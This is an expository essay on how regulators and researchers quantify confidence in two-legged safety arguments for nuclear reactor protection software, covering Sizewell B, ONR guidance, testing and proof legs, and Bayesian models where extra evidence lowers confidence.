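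The two systems together were required to have a pfd of one in 10 million, according to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's present nuclear regulator, wrote for its inspectors. A typical way to reach that figure was to multiply a claimed pfd of one in 1,000 for the primary system by one in 10,000 for the secondary system. Multiplying is valid only if the systems fail independently. If the secondary system failed on one in 100 of the demands that defeated the primary system, the pair would fail on one in 100,000 demands, which is 100 times the required pfd.

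The justification for multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities relied on the secondary system being simple and hardware-based. It could not contain the same programming mistakes as the primary system, but its designers might still have shared the primary designers' mistaken beliefs about when the reactor needed to shut down.

Each system also has four redundant channels and acts when two of them call for it. This protects against broken components but not against a fault in a program that all four channels run. The regulator therefore had to judge the software itself.

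### The special case procedure

The regulator at the time was the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. Its inspectors could estimate the reliability of a pump from the failure records of similar pumps, but a newly written program has no such records. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes the "special case procedure" that the inspectorate developed for this problem. This procedure is the basis of the two-legged argument for the primary system.

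In the kind of argument Bloomfield and Littlewood describe, the leg about the development process might cover the developers' procedures and their rating on the Capability Maturity Model, a scale for how well an organization manages software development. The leg about the finished system might include static analysis, which examines code without running it, and operational testing. Experts judge the evidence in both legs.

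The inspectorate published its requirements for the software, which a minister summarised in 1991 as excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the software until the company had made an acceptable safety case. A minister explained in Hansard (1992) that comparison with international standards was only one part of the inspectorate's assessment.

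*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how analysts examined the primary system's code after its developers had written it. This kind of analysis assumes that the reactor's computers will run the same code that the analysts examined. The assumption could be false, because the compiler that translates the source code into machine instructions might introduce a fault. Ward cites a paper by Pavey and Winsborrow, of Nuclear Electric, on how to demonstrate that the contents of the memory chips are equivalent to the source code. Their check makes the assumption more credible, but it does not look for more faults in the program.

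The inspectorate eventually accepted a pfd of one in a thousand for the primary system, but it did not derive this figure from a formula. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues explain in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1998) that assessors usually combined different kinds of evidence by informal expert judgment. Assessment reports typically listed the items of evidence without explaining how one item supported or weakened another, so most of the argument stayed in the assessor's mind, where nobody else could check it.

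A study group advising the regulator had similar concerns. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), recommended that official guidance recognize how much confidence an assessor can place in an estimate of risk, as well as the estimate itself. The group thought that only "quite modest" reliability could be demonstrated for software, and advised that safety cases should not depend on more. It also wanted the organizations involved in licensing Sizewell B to record their experience while people still remembered it.

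### What British nuclear guidance asks for now

ONR has kept the two legs and calls them "production excellence" and "independent confidence building." For production excellence, the developer has to show that it followed good practice from the first specification to the commissioned system. This includes testing every function and having people who did not specify or design the system check it against its specification. For independent confidence building, a team with no connection to the suppliers examines the final software, preferably with different methods. The team normally starts only after the manufacturer has finished its checks, so that it assesses the product that will go into the plant.

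If an assessment finds weaknesses in the production process, the developer has to compensate for them, perhaps with additional static analysis. The developer can't then present the same analysis as independent confidence building. ONR expects static analysis used for that purpose to be suitably different, for example by using another tool. Otherwise, one piece of evidence could support both legs, and the argument would look more diverse than it was.

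ONR also recognizes that a discovery in one leg can weaken the other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the faults cast doubt on the process that produced the software. The developer has to correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. A strong leg may reduce what ONR requires from the other, but both have to be sound.

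A developer who does not go through this procedure can generally claim a pfd of only about 3 in 10 for a computer-based system. With the procedure, the lowest pfd ONR considers justifiable for a single system is one in 10,000. ONR strongly recommends statistical testing, in which testers draw inputs at random in the proportions expected in real use. Supporting a pfd of one in 10,000 takes 46,000 failure-free tests for 99% confidence, or about 7,000 for 50% confidence. ONR accepts the lower confidence only for best estimates in models of the whole plant's risk.

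The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* reports that the energy company EDF planned 50,000 such tests for the protection system at Hinkley Point C, a newer British power station. When ONR reviewed that type of reactor, the independent measures for its protection system also included static analysis and compiler validation.

Even so, ONR does not accept two pieces of software as a substitute for the arrangement at Sizewell B without special justification. Despite significant research, it still regards as open the question of whether an assessor can multiply the pfds of two complex computer-based systems. If a plant needs a pfd below one in 10,000, ONR normally expects a simple hardware backup.

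Recent designs have followed this approach. For the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, ONR reported that the applicant had found significant shortfalls in the production excellence of its computer platform and planned further work to address them. The secondary protection system used separate, hardware-based technology, which ONR considered adequately diverse.

Regulators elsewhere divide the evidence differently. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors*, by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software (2026), sets out the shared position of eleven organizations in nine countries, including ONR. It calls for evidence about the product, the development process, and the competence of the staff. The developer and the regulator must agree at the start of a project how each type will contribute to the safety case. The task force considers that its positions also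 apply to AI in nuclear plants.

Agreeing in advance on the role of each piece of evidence makes an argument easier to follow, but it doesn't show how much confidence the argument justifies. Knowing this matters partly because safety arguments are expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a safety system for the RER railway in Paris that had about 20,000 lines of code and required 100 person-years of safety assurance. A developer might reasonably ask what it would gain from a second argument.

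The legs at Sizewell B are hard to analyze mathematically because each depends on experts weighing many kinds of evidence. Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 offers a simpler pair of legs, one a logical proof and the other a statistical claim based on testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood used legs of these two kinds to develop their model.

### Why more testing cannot remove every doubt

In the model, the testing leg supports the claim that a protection system's software has a pfd below one in a thousand. The evidence is 4,603 demands without a failure. The leg assumes that the tests represent the demands the system will meet in operation and that these demands are statistically independent.

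The number comes from 0.999ⁿ, the chance that a program with a pfd of exactly one in a thousand survives n demands without failing. This chance first falls below 1% when n is 4,603. To get a probability that the claim is true, the assessor also needs an opinion about the pfd before seeing any tests. If the assessor starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the remaining doubt after n successful demands is 0.999ⁿ⁺¹, which is almost the same as 0.999ⁿ.

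Bloomfield and Littlewood use α for the doubt that the evidence leaves even if the assumptions are true. Let p be the chance that they are false. Total doubt has a contribution from each possibility:

doubt = P(claim is false, given true assumptions) × (1 − p) + P(claim is false, given false assumptions) × p.

The first probability is at most α. The second is hard to estimate, since a program may be reliable even if its tests were unrepresentative. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously set it to 1, which gives

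doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p.

With α and p both at 1%, the limit is 1.99%, so a 1% chance of a false assumption roughly doubles the doubt. The table shows how this limit changes as the number of tests increases.

| Demands without a failure | Doubt left by the evidence (α) | Limit on total doubt, p = 1% | Limit on total doubt, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,302 | 10% | 10.90% | 19.00% |
| 4,603 | 1% | 1.99% | 10.90% |
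| 6,905 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 10.09% |
| 9,206 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10.01% |

More tests reduce α, but the limit never falls below p. When p is 10%, doubling the number of tests from 4,603 to 9,206 lowers the limit by less than one percentage point. Halving p instead would lower it to about 6%.

Further tests may not help. Suppose that 1% of real demands involve a sequence of valve failures that the test designers overlooked. If the program fails on a fifth of these demands, its pfd is at least 2 in 1,000, which is twice the claimed limit. Even a million tests would not reveal this, because none of them would include the sequence.

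ONR describes in more detail the conditions for valid statistical tests. The inputs have to occur in realistic proportions, the system has to start each test in an identical state, and its configuration has to match the one in the plant. Testers also need a reliable oracle, which ONR says can be hard to create. A mistake about any of these conditions could make the results misleading, so each possible mistake contributes to p.

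### Adding a second leg

A second leg can help if it relies on different assumptions. Suppose two legs support the same claim. Each has a chance p of relying on a false assumption, and each leaves doubt α if its assumptions are true. Let r be the chance that both legs rely on false assumptions.

As long as at least one leg has true assumptions, the assessor can rely on that leg and ignore the other, so the doubt is at most α. The chance of this is 1 − r. Otherwise, neither leg is trustworthy, and Bloomfield and Littlewood again assume the worst, that the claim is false. Therefore,

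doubt ≤ α(1 − r) + r.

This is the formula for one leg with r in place of p. Subtracting it from the formula for one leg gives the benefit of the second:

reduction in the limit on doubt = (1 − α) × (p − r).

The term p − r is the chance that the first leg's assumptions are false while the second leg's are true. The second leg helps only in this case. If p is small, p − r is small too, so the second leg adds little, and the developer might do better to collect more evidence for the first leg.

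Bloomfield and Littlewood give examples in which α and p are both 0.1, so one leg justifies 81% confidence. The table shows the effect of adding a second leg. The last column shows a further calculation that gives credit for the evidence in both legs.

| Chance that both have false assumptions (r) | Chance that the second does, if the first does | Confidence by the formula | Confidence with the evidence combined |
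|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 97.2% |
| 0.005 | 5% | 89.55% | 96.8% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 89.1% | 96.4% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 85.5% | 93.2% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 81% | 89.1% |

At r = 0.01, the two legs' assumptions are as likely to be false together as if they were independent. The second leg then raises confidence from 81% to 89.1%, restoring almost all the confidence lost through doubtful assumptions. At r = 0.05, nearly half of that gain has disappeared. At r = 0.1, one leg's assumptions are never false without the other's, so under the formula the second leg adds no confidence.

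Bloomfield and Littlewood present the formula as a special case in which the two sets of assumptions are "mutually exclusive," meaning that they are never both true. This does not fit their own numbers. If at least one set were always false, p would be (1 + r)/2, which is at least 0.5, but they use p = 0.1. The formula holds without this condition, because the argument above requires only that doubt is at most α whenever either leg has true assumptions. Bloomfield and Littlewood also get the same 89.1% when they work out the case of independent assumptions separately.

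The argument treats p and r as fixed, although seeing the evidence may change an assessor's opinion of the assumptions. It also supposes that a leg with false assumptions can be ignored without affecting the other leg. These simplifications matter because a favorable second leg can lower confidence.

In another respect, the formula is too cautious. It gives two valid legs no more weight than one, so confidence never exceeds 90% in these examples. Bloomfield and Littlewood also consider the opposite extreme, in which two valid legs make the claim certain. They call this approach perhaps unrealistically optimistic. It raises confidence to 97.2% if the assumptions are independent.

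The last column of the table is an intermediate case. Each leg is a campaign of about 2,300 tests on the same program, enough to leave 10% doubt if its assumptions are true. If the assumptions of both campaigns are true, the two amount to a single campaign of about 4,600 tests, which leaves 1% doubt. When the assumptions are independent, the confidence is 96.4%, the same as multiplying the doubts of the two legs (0.19 × 0.19 = 0.0361) and subtracting the result from 1.

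For legs with the same assumptions, it also raises confidence from 81% to 89.1%, because the second campaign extends the first. A developer who sees a benefit from a second leg therefore needs to know where it came from. More work of the same kind can provide the extra evidence that reduces α, but reducing the harm from a false assumption requires a leg that doesn't depend on that assumption.

### A proof leg and a testing leg

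The formula is different for a pair of legs like the one in Defence Standard 00-55. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's proof leg, the evidence is a mathematical proof that the program implements its formal specification. The assumption is that the specification correctly states what the engineers need the system to do. If this assumption holds, the software has no faults, so its pfd is below one in a thousand. This leg has no α because a valid proof leaves no statistical doubt.

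Let pA be the chance that the testing leg's assumptions are false, and pB the chance that the proof leg's assumption is false. Used alone, the proof leaves a doubt of at most pB. With both legs, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumption is false. Two possibilities then remain. If the testing leg's assumptions are true, the tests still limit the doubt to α. If they are false too, the assessor again assumes the worst. This gives

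doubt ≤ α × (pB − r) + r,

where r is again the chance that both legs have false assumptions. With α, pA and pB all at 0.1, independence makes r equal to 0.01, so

doubt ≤ 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.01) + 0.01 = 0.019.

Combined confidence is therefore 98.1%, compared with 81% for testing alone and 90% for the proof alone. Testing alone could not have reached this level even if its assumptions were certain to hold, because its evidence would still leave 10% doubt. But the result is sensitive to independence. If r is 0.05, confidence falls to 94.5%, and if r is 0.1, it falls to 90%, so testing adds nothing to the proof.

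Whether the assumptions are close to independent depends heavily on the test oracle. Suppose a reactor has to shut down at 340 degrees but somebody writes 350 in the formal specification. The verification will succeed, because the program does what the specification requires. If the testers take their expected results from the same specification, every test at 345 degrees will pass too. Tests judged against the original engineering requirements could expose the mistake. Bloomfield and Littlewood mean this second kind of test when they say that successful testing can increase confidence in a proof's assumption.

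A confidence of 90% in the proof's assumption is also generous. Bloomfield and Littlewood say there is a consensus that claims of complete perfection are not believable for systems of even modest complexity. If the assessor is only 50% confident in the assumption, and independence still holds, combined confidence falls from 98.1% to 90.5%. Even then, the proof adds nearly ten percentage points to the 81% confidence from testing.

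### When one test fails

The two legs also depend on each other through their evidence. If the software fails a single test because of a fault that the proof was meant to rule out, confidence in the proof leg falls to zero. The assessor is left with only the testing leg, which is now weaker because its results include a failure.

Suppose the test leg uses the full run of 4,603 demands, so that α is 1%, and pA and pB are both still 10%. If there are no failures and the assumptions are independent, the two legs together justify 98.9% confidence. If there is one failure, the proof leg can no longer support the claim and α rises to about 5.6%, assuming the same starting opinion about the pfd as before, so confidence falls to about 85%.

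Bloomfield and Littlewood note that after one failure, the testing leg needs 6,635 successful demands to support its claim with 99% confidence. If the failure came during the original run, that means 2,033 more successes. But the 99% holds only if the assumptions about the tests are true, and the developer has lost the other leg, which compensated for a false assumption. If there is a 10% chance that the assumptions are false, the extra successes raise overall confidence only to 89.1%, and no amount of further testing would bring it above 90%.

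In practice, the developer would repair the fault. The earlier tests would then have been run on a different program, so the testers would have to show that the repair worked and had not introduced a new fault. Bloomfield and Littlewood do not calculate this case, but they suggest that the earlier proof might still justify some confidence if there were good evidence that the repair was effective.

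Confidence based on the two-legged argument should drop sharply after one failure, because the failure shows that the proof was misleading. An assessor with only the proof would still have been 90% confident in a false claim of perfection. Under ONR's rule about faults found by the independent team, each discovery similarly lowers confidence in the production process, though by less.

### Estimating the overlap

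All these calculations need a value for r, and Bloomfield and Littlewood acknowledge that assigning values to such probabilities is a "huge difficulty." They expect the assumptions of two legs to be false together more often than independence predicts, for a reason similar to Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of coincident failures. If an assessor learns that the tests did not represent real operation, this suggests that the engineers understand the plant less well than they thought and may also have made mistakes in the formal specification.

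A developer could try to choose legs whose assumptions are unlikely to be false together, as forced diversity does for programs. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this might be easier for arguments than for programs, because people may understand the weaknesses of arguments better. But choosing such legs would probably mean assuming less in each, and a leg that assumes less needs more evidence to reach the same confidence. Suppose the weaker assumptions halve r from 0.05 to 0.025, but α rises from 0.1 to 0.15 because the developer cannot afford the extra evidence. By the formula for two similar legs, confidence falls from 85.5% to 82.9%, even though the legs have become more diverse.

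An assessor can sometimes find a minimum for r. If both legs rely on the same assumption, r cannot be smaller than the chance that it is false. For a protection system, both legs may assume that the stated requirements are what the plant needs. A well-run development process and a thorough examination of the code could both succeed with the wrong requirements, and the 1998 study group warned that errors made at the requirements stage generally have the most serious impact. If there is a 3% chance that the requirements are wrong and α is 0.1, the formula cannot give more than 87.3% confidence, however different the legs are in other ways. ONR asks the independent team to check whether the specification is adequate as well as whether the software meets it. If the team does this without relying on the developer's understanding of the plant, the two legs no longer share the assumption that the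 requirements are right.

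## When a second leg adds little or lowers confidence

Bloomfield and Littlewood's formulas don't account for evidence changing an assessor's opinion of the assumptions behind it. For example, an engineer who expected a long test campaign to reveal several failures, but sees none, may start to suspect the test equipment. Littlewood and Wright's model in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007) allows for this. In many of their examples, a second leg increases confidence, though by less when the assumptions of the two legs tend to be false together. In others, it adds almost nothing or leaves the assessor less confident than one leg alone would.

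### A specification and an oracle that may be wrong

The model describes a two-legged argument like the one in Defence Standard 00-55, with a formal verification of the program and a series of tests. The claim is again that the pfd is no worse than one in a thousand. The unknowns are the pfd, whether the specification is right, and whether the test oracle is right. The assessor sees only whether the program passed verification and whether the tests ran without a failure.

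A wrong specification makes a high pfd more likely. It may also make the oracle wrong, since testers often work out the expected results from the specification. The verification result depends on the specification and the program's true quality, while the test result depends on the oracle and the pfd. A model of this kind is a Bayesian belief network. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables influencing it, and once some results are observed, Bayes' theorem gives the revised probabilities of the other variables.

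Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every program passes verification if the specification is wrong, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. If the oracle is correct, a program with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of s passes all n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. They also assume that the tests represent real use perfectly, which they admit is unrealistic.

In one example, the assessor is 80% confident in the specification and 80% confident in the oracle, and thinks there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. The program has a 50% chance of being perfect (never failing) if the specification is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The pfd of an imperfect program averages one in a thousand, and about 37% of imperfect programs have a higher one. When the specification is right, verification rejects 10% of perfect programs and accepts 10% of imperfect ones. There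 are 4,602 tests.

The table applies these beliefs to 10,000 imaginary projects.

| Specification | Oracle | Projects | Both legs succeed | Both succeed, but the pfd is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7,000 | 3,212 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,000 | 500 | 18.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,000 | 343 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 | 294.4 |
| All projects | | 10,000 | 5,055 | 313.6 |

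Both legs succeed in 5,055 projects, and the claim is false in 313.6 of these, so the remaining doubt is 6.2%. Almost all of this doubt comes from projects in which the specification and the oracle are both wrong, because both legs then succeed whatever the program is like. These projects make up 10% of all projects but 20% of those in which both legs succeed. The simpler formulas would have kept their share at 10%.

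Before any evidence, the assessor's doubt was 21%. Verification alone reduces it to 12%, and testing alone to 7.4%. Adding verification to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt that testing leaves. The next table varies how closely the assessor thinks the specification and the oracle are linked, while keeping the chance that each is right at 80%. Littlewood and Wright report the figures for the 50% row, and the others follow from their formula.

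| Chance that the oracle is wrong, if the specification is | Doubt after verification alone | After testing alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no link) | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 70% | 12.3% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 12.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

If errors in the specification and the test oracle are independent, adding verification halves the doubt that remains after testing. If the oracle has a 70% chance of being wrong when the specification is wrong, adding verification makes no difference. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, an assessor who has seen the tests succeed becomes slightly less confident on learning that verification also succeeded.

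The link between the specification and the oracle matters even more if verification never makes a mistake when the specification is right. The doubt after both legs is then 0.022% if a wrong specification always comes with a right oracle, but 9.8% if it always comes with a wrong oracle.

### The example in which doubt falls by almost two-thirds

The paper's abstract mentions a "reasonably plausible" example in which a second leg reduces doubt to a third of its original value. In this example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and both together leave 4.5%, which is about three-eighths of the original rather than a third. Littlewood and Wright introduce it as a case in which the correctness of the specification and the correctness of the oracle have a covariance of 0.075, slightly higher than in the previous example. That covariance would mean that the two tend to be right or wrong together.

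The probabilities that they print do not fit this description. There is a 25% chance that both are right, a 40% chance that only the specification is right, a 25% chance that only the oracle is right, and a 10% chance that both are wrong. The specification is therefore right with probability 0.65 and the oracle with probability 0.50, so

covariance = P(both right) − P(specification right) × P(oracle right) = 0.25 − 0.65 × 0.50 = −0.075.

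The paper's formula gives 4.5% only with the printed probabilities, so the negative sign is not just a misprint in the table of probabilities. If the specification and oracle keep the same separate chances of being right but are independent, the doubt after both legs is 6.9%. With a covariance of +0.075, it is 9.1%.

The large gain therefore depends on assumptions that tend not to be false together. In the printed example, the oracle has a 62% chance of being wrong when the specification is right, but only a 29% chance when the specification is wrong. This might happen if testers who distrusted a specification took more care to find the expected results elsewhere. More often, an error in the specification would make an error in the oracle more likely, as Littlewood and Wright themselves expect. With a positive covariance of the size they state, the second leg would remove only about a quarter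 of the doubt.

### How good news can lower confidence

A successful verification or test can make an assessor more suspicious of the specification or oracle behind it, because success is more likely when the specification or oracle is wrong. In the first example above, half of the programs pass verification if the specification is right, but all of them pass if it is wrong. A successful verification therefore raises the chance of a wrong specification from 20% to 33%. It still lowers the overall doubt, because it also rules out most imperfect programs when the specification is right.

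This suspicion can outweigh the benefit even with a single leg. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, a program goes through 17,921 tests without a failure, and confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8%. The assessor had expected a program built from a correct specification to have a pfd of about 4 in 10,000, which is well within the limit but should have caused about seven failures during the tests. The chance of seeing none was less than 1% with a correct oracle, whereas a wrong oracle would never report a failure. The assessor therefore raises the chance of a wrong oracle from 0.6% to 47%. In this assessor's opinion, a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, which almost certainly means a high pfd.

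Littlewood and Wright then searched by computer for cases in which each leg raises confidence by itself but both together give less confidence than one of them alone. The table shows one case they found, with 10,006 tests.

| Successful evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is wrong | Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.01% | 0.034% | 0.033% |
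| Verification | 96.59% | 3.85% | 3.72% |
| Testing | 99.96% | 0.042% | 0.042% |
| Both | 96.71% | 3.73% | 3.72% |

An assessor who has seen only the tests has 0.04% doubt about the claim. Learning that the verification also succeeded raises that doubt to 3.3%, nearly ninety times as much.

This happens because the assessor believes that programs are hardly ever perfect. If the specification is right, less than 1% of programs should pass verification, and if it is wrong, all of them will. A pass therefore makes a wrong specification about a hundred times as likely as before. A pass also helps by ruling out nearly all imperfect programs if the specification is right. Without test results, this benefit is larger, because the assessor starts with 20% doubt, almost all of it about programs built from a right specification. But successful tests have already ruled out nearly all the dangerous programs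 in that group, so a pass then does little except make the assessor more suspicious that the specification is wrong.

Littlewood and Wright emphasize the tests more in their own explanation, arguing that successful tests cast doubt on the oracle and therefore on the specification, which undermines the verification leg. This effect is small in their figures. Testing raises the chance of a wrong specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and most of the change comes from the verification.

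Littlewood and Wright also point out that some of the beliefs in this example are probably unrealistic. The assessor starts out almost certain that the specification is right, and thinks that an imperfect program may well fail on nearly every demand. They leave open whether real experts would hold beliefs that produce a reversal. The beliefs in their first example are less extreme. It also produces a reversal when the specification and oracle are always wrong together, but doubt rises only from 8.8% to 10.4%.

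That smaller reversal depends on the cautious assumption that every program passes verification against a wrong specification. In practice, many programs would fail, because a program matches a wrong specification only if it contains the same mistake. If only half of them passed, a successful verification would no longer be evidence against the specification, and by the same formula the two legs together would leave 6.3% doubt, less than testing alone. A check is therefore more useful if it is hard to pass even when its assumptions are false.

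A second leg can also add almost nothing without lowering confidence. In another example, a successful verification raises confidence from 59.1% to 67.018%, and 19,921 successful tests then raise it only to 67.025%. The assessor thinks there is a 43% chance that the specification is wrong, in which case the oracle is almost certainly wrong too and the tests can reveal nothing. If the specification is right, verification has already excluded the bad programs. The same tests without the verification would have given 70.8% confidence, so this is another case where one leg gives more confidence than two.

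Littlewood and Wright found no example of the opposite reversal, in which successful tests lower the confidence that a successful verification has provided. They suspect that their model rules it out. For a claim that the program is perfect, they can prove it. A perfect program never fails a test, so

P(perfect, given both successes) = P(perfect and verified) / P(verified and no failures).

The tests leave the top of this fraction unchanged and cannot make the bottom larger, so they cannot lower confidence.

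A second piece of evidence in a safety argument can make the first one less believable. Systems differ in this respect, because a second channel cannot make the first one fail, so a 1-out-of-2 system never fails more often than its better channel. Littlewood and Wright did not expect reversals in confidence when they built the model, and they warn engineers not to rely on a belief network just because a computer has calculated its results. Someone who entered a single set of beliefs and read off the final confidence would probably not notice a reversal.

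### Limits that do not require independence

An assessor who knows nothing about the link between two assumptions can still set limits on the chance that both are false. Suppose that one is false with probability p and the other with probability q. Both cannot be false more often than either one is, and the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 1. It follows that

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both false) ≤ min(p, q).

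In the example with the large gain, the specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance, so the chance that both are wrong can be anything from 0 to 35% (the Fréchet bounds). Littlewood and Wright used 10%, and independence would give 17.5%. Their formula gives a doubt after both legs of 0.75% if that chance is 0, and 11.6% if it is 35%. Since each leg alone left a doubt of about 12%, an assessor who assumes nothing about how the two errors are related can claim almost no benefit from the second leg.

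*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) considers two lines of evidence for the same claim, each of which justifies 49% confidence. Together they might justify anything from 49%, if they remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. If the two lines were independent, the combined confidence would be 74%. When an assessor cannot justify assuming independence, the cautious choice is to use the confidence from the stronger line alone.

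Even that choice is not always cautious enough. The Fréchet bounds apply to probabilities that an assessor holds at the same time, but the assessor's beliefs after testing alone differ from those after testing and verification. In the reversal above, the stronger leg alone gives 99.96% confidence and the pair gives 96.71%. Under the initial probabilities, the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong is at most 0.033%, but after the evidence it is 3.72%. To use the bounds safely, an assessor has to re-estimate both probabilities after seeing all the results.

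For two channels of a system, Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, suggest an approach between assuming independence and assuming nothing. They ask for the assessor's probability that the channels fail together no more often than independence would predict. A simple calculation shows how much this probability matters. Suppose that each channel is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, the assessor is 90% sure that the pair is no worse than independent, and the worst case applies otherwise. Then

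P(both fail) ≤ 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001.

This is one failure in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the figure under independence. Being 99% sure of independence would improve it to about one in 90,000. Even a small doubt about independence affects the result far more than the product of the two pfds does.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. They considered a system like Sizewell B's. Nobody would claim that its complex primary system (channel A) is free of faults, but engineers might claim this about the much simpler secondary system (channel B). The engineers could then estimate the probability that B is imperfect instead of estimating its pfd.

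Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if its design will never cause a critical failure, however long the channel is in use. It does not have to satisfy every detail of its written requirements, which may be wrong. The definition excludes hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better.

Let pA be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and pB the chance that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

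P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If the assessor already knows that A fails on one demand in 1,000, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A will fail on the next random demand.

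Eckhardt and Lee's objection to multiplying pfds does not apply here, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect B is no help.

The drawback is that the assessor needs much stronger evidence about B. At Sizewell B, where the primary system has a pfd of one in 1,000, this bound would meet the joint target of one in 10 million only if the secondary system had at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect. Testing alone can hardly support a probability that low, and Littlewood and Rushby also look to formal proof and a specification that captures what matters for safety. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* investigates whether operating experience with similar earlier systems could help.

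The bound also covers only the two channels, so the equipment that connects them has to be very simple. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330 used a poor algorithm to filter false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The filtering software had no diverse backup. Two different channels given the same wrongly filtered readings could both fail, even if one would have been perfect with correct readings.

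A further difficulty is that nobody knows pA and pB exactly. The assessor has to average over the values that they might have, so the bound becomes

E[pA × pB] = E[pA] × E[pB] + Cov(pA, pB).

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the engineers understood the plant. If they did, pA is one in 10,000 and pB is 1%. If they did not, pA is one in 100 and pB is 50%. The averages are about 0.0011 for pA and 0.059 for pB, and their product is about 64 in a million. The average of pA × pB is about 501 in a million, nearly eight times as high, because the same misunderstanding would raise both probabilities.

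Littlewood and Rushby have therefore moved the dependence from the channels to the assessor's beliefs. The problem is still easier, because the assessor no longer has to estimate how often two faulty programs fail on the same demand. Littlewood and Rushby also show that, under plausible assumptions, the assessor can obtain a cautious bound from three estimates instead of a full description of these beliefs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to the dependence in the assessor's beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

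### Calculating confidence for a whole safety case

A real safety case contains many claims, each supported by others. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the main claim from confidence in the underlying evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these techniques for NASA and found counterexamples to nine. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for testing it.

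Their counterexamples slightly change a technique's own example to see whether the result still makes sense. In some, the average is high despite a lack of evidence about one hazard. For example, if a safety case has 95% confidence that each of 19 hazards is under control and no confidence about a twentieth, the simple average is still 90%. In others, the result depends on how the developer divides up the argument. The average of 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims with 95% confidence each raises it to 90.9%.

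In one technique based on belief networks, the completeness of the list of hazards had little effect on confidence in the system's safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A developer with no idea what the hazards were could have used this result to justify putting the system into service.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that any technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Most proposals offered only an example with a plausible answer. One reported an experiment with 31 master's students, but the researchers apparently used the same data to adjust the technique and to test it. Another reported a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the proposed technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that regulators should not rely on such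 techniques without further validation.

Bloomfield and Rushby designed their method partly as a reply. Before calculating anything, reviewers look for objections to the safety case and check that its reasoning is logically sound. They then choose a formula for each step based on how the supporting claims relate. The table shows the results for three supporting claims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

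| How the supporting claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, with an unknown link | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Product of conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal part of the problem | Average | 85% |
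| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the problem | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| They remove the same doubts | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each independently supports the whole claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore leave 45% doubt or 0.3%, depending on how the reviewers judge the links. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to an AI safety case in which the developer has to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case and then take the system offline. Each step depends on the previous one, so confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% multiply to about 22%. Treating the steps as independent support for the claim would have given about 96%.

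Their method deals sensibly with the possibility that the list of hazards is incomplete. Each step can have a "sideclaim," a condition on which its reasoning depends, and the reviewers multiply by their confidence in it. If the sideclaim is that the hazard list is complete, reducing confidence in it from 99.9% to 0.01% reduces confidence in safety from 89.9% to 0.009%.

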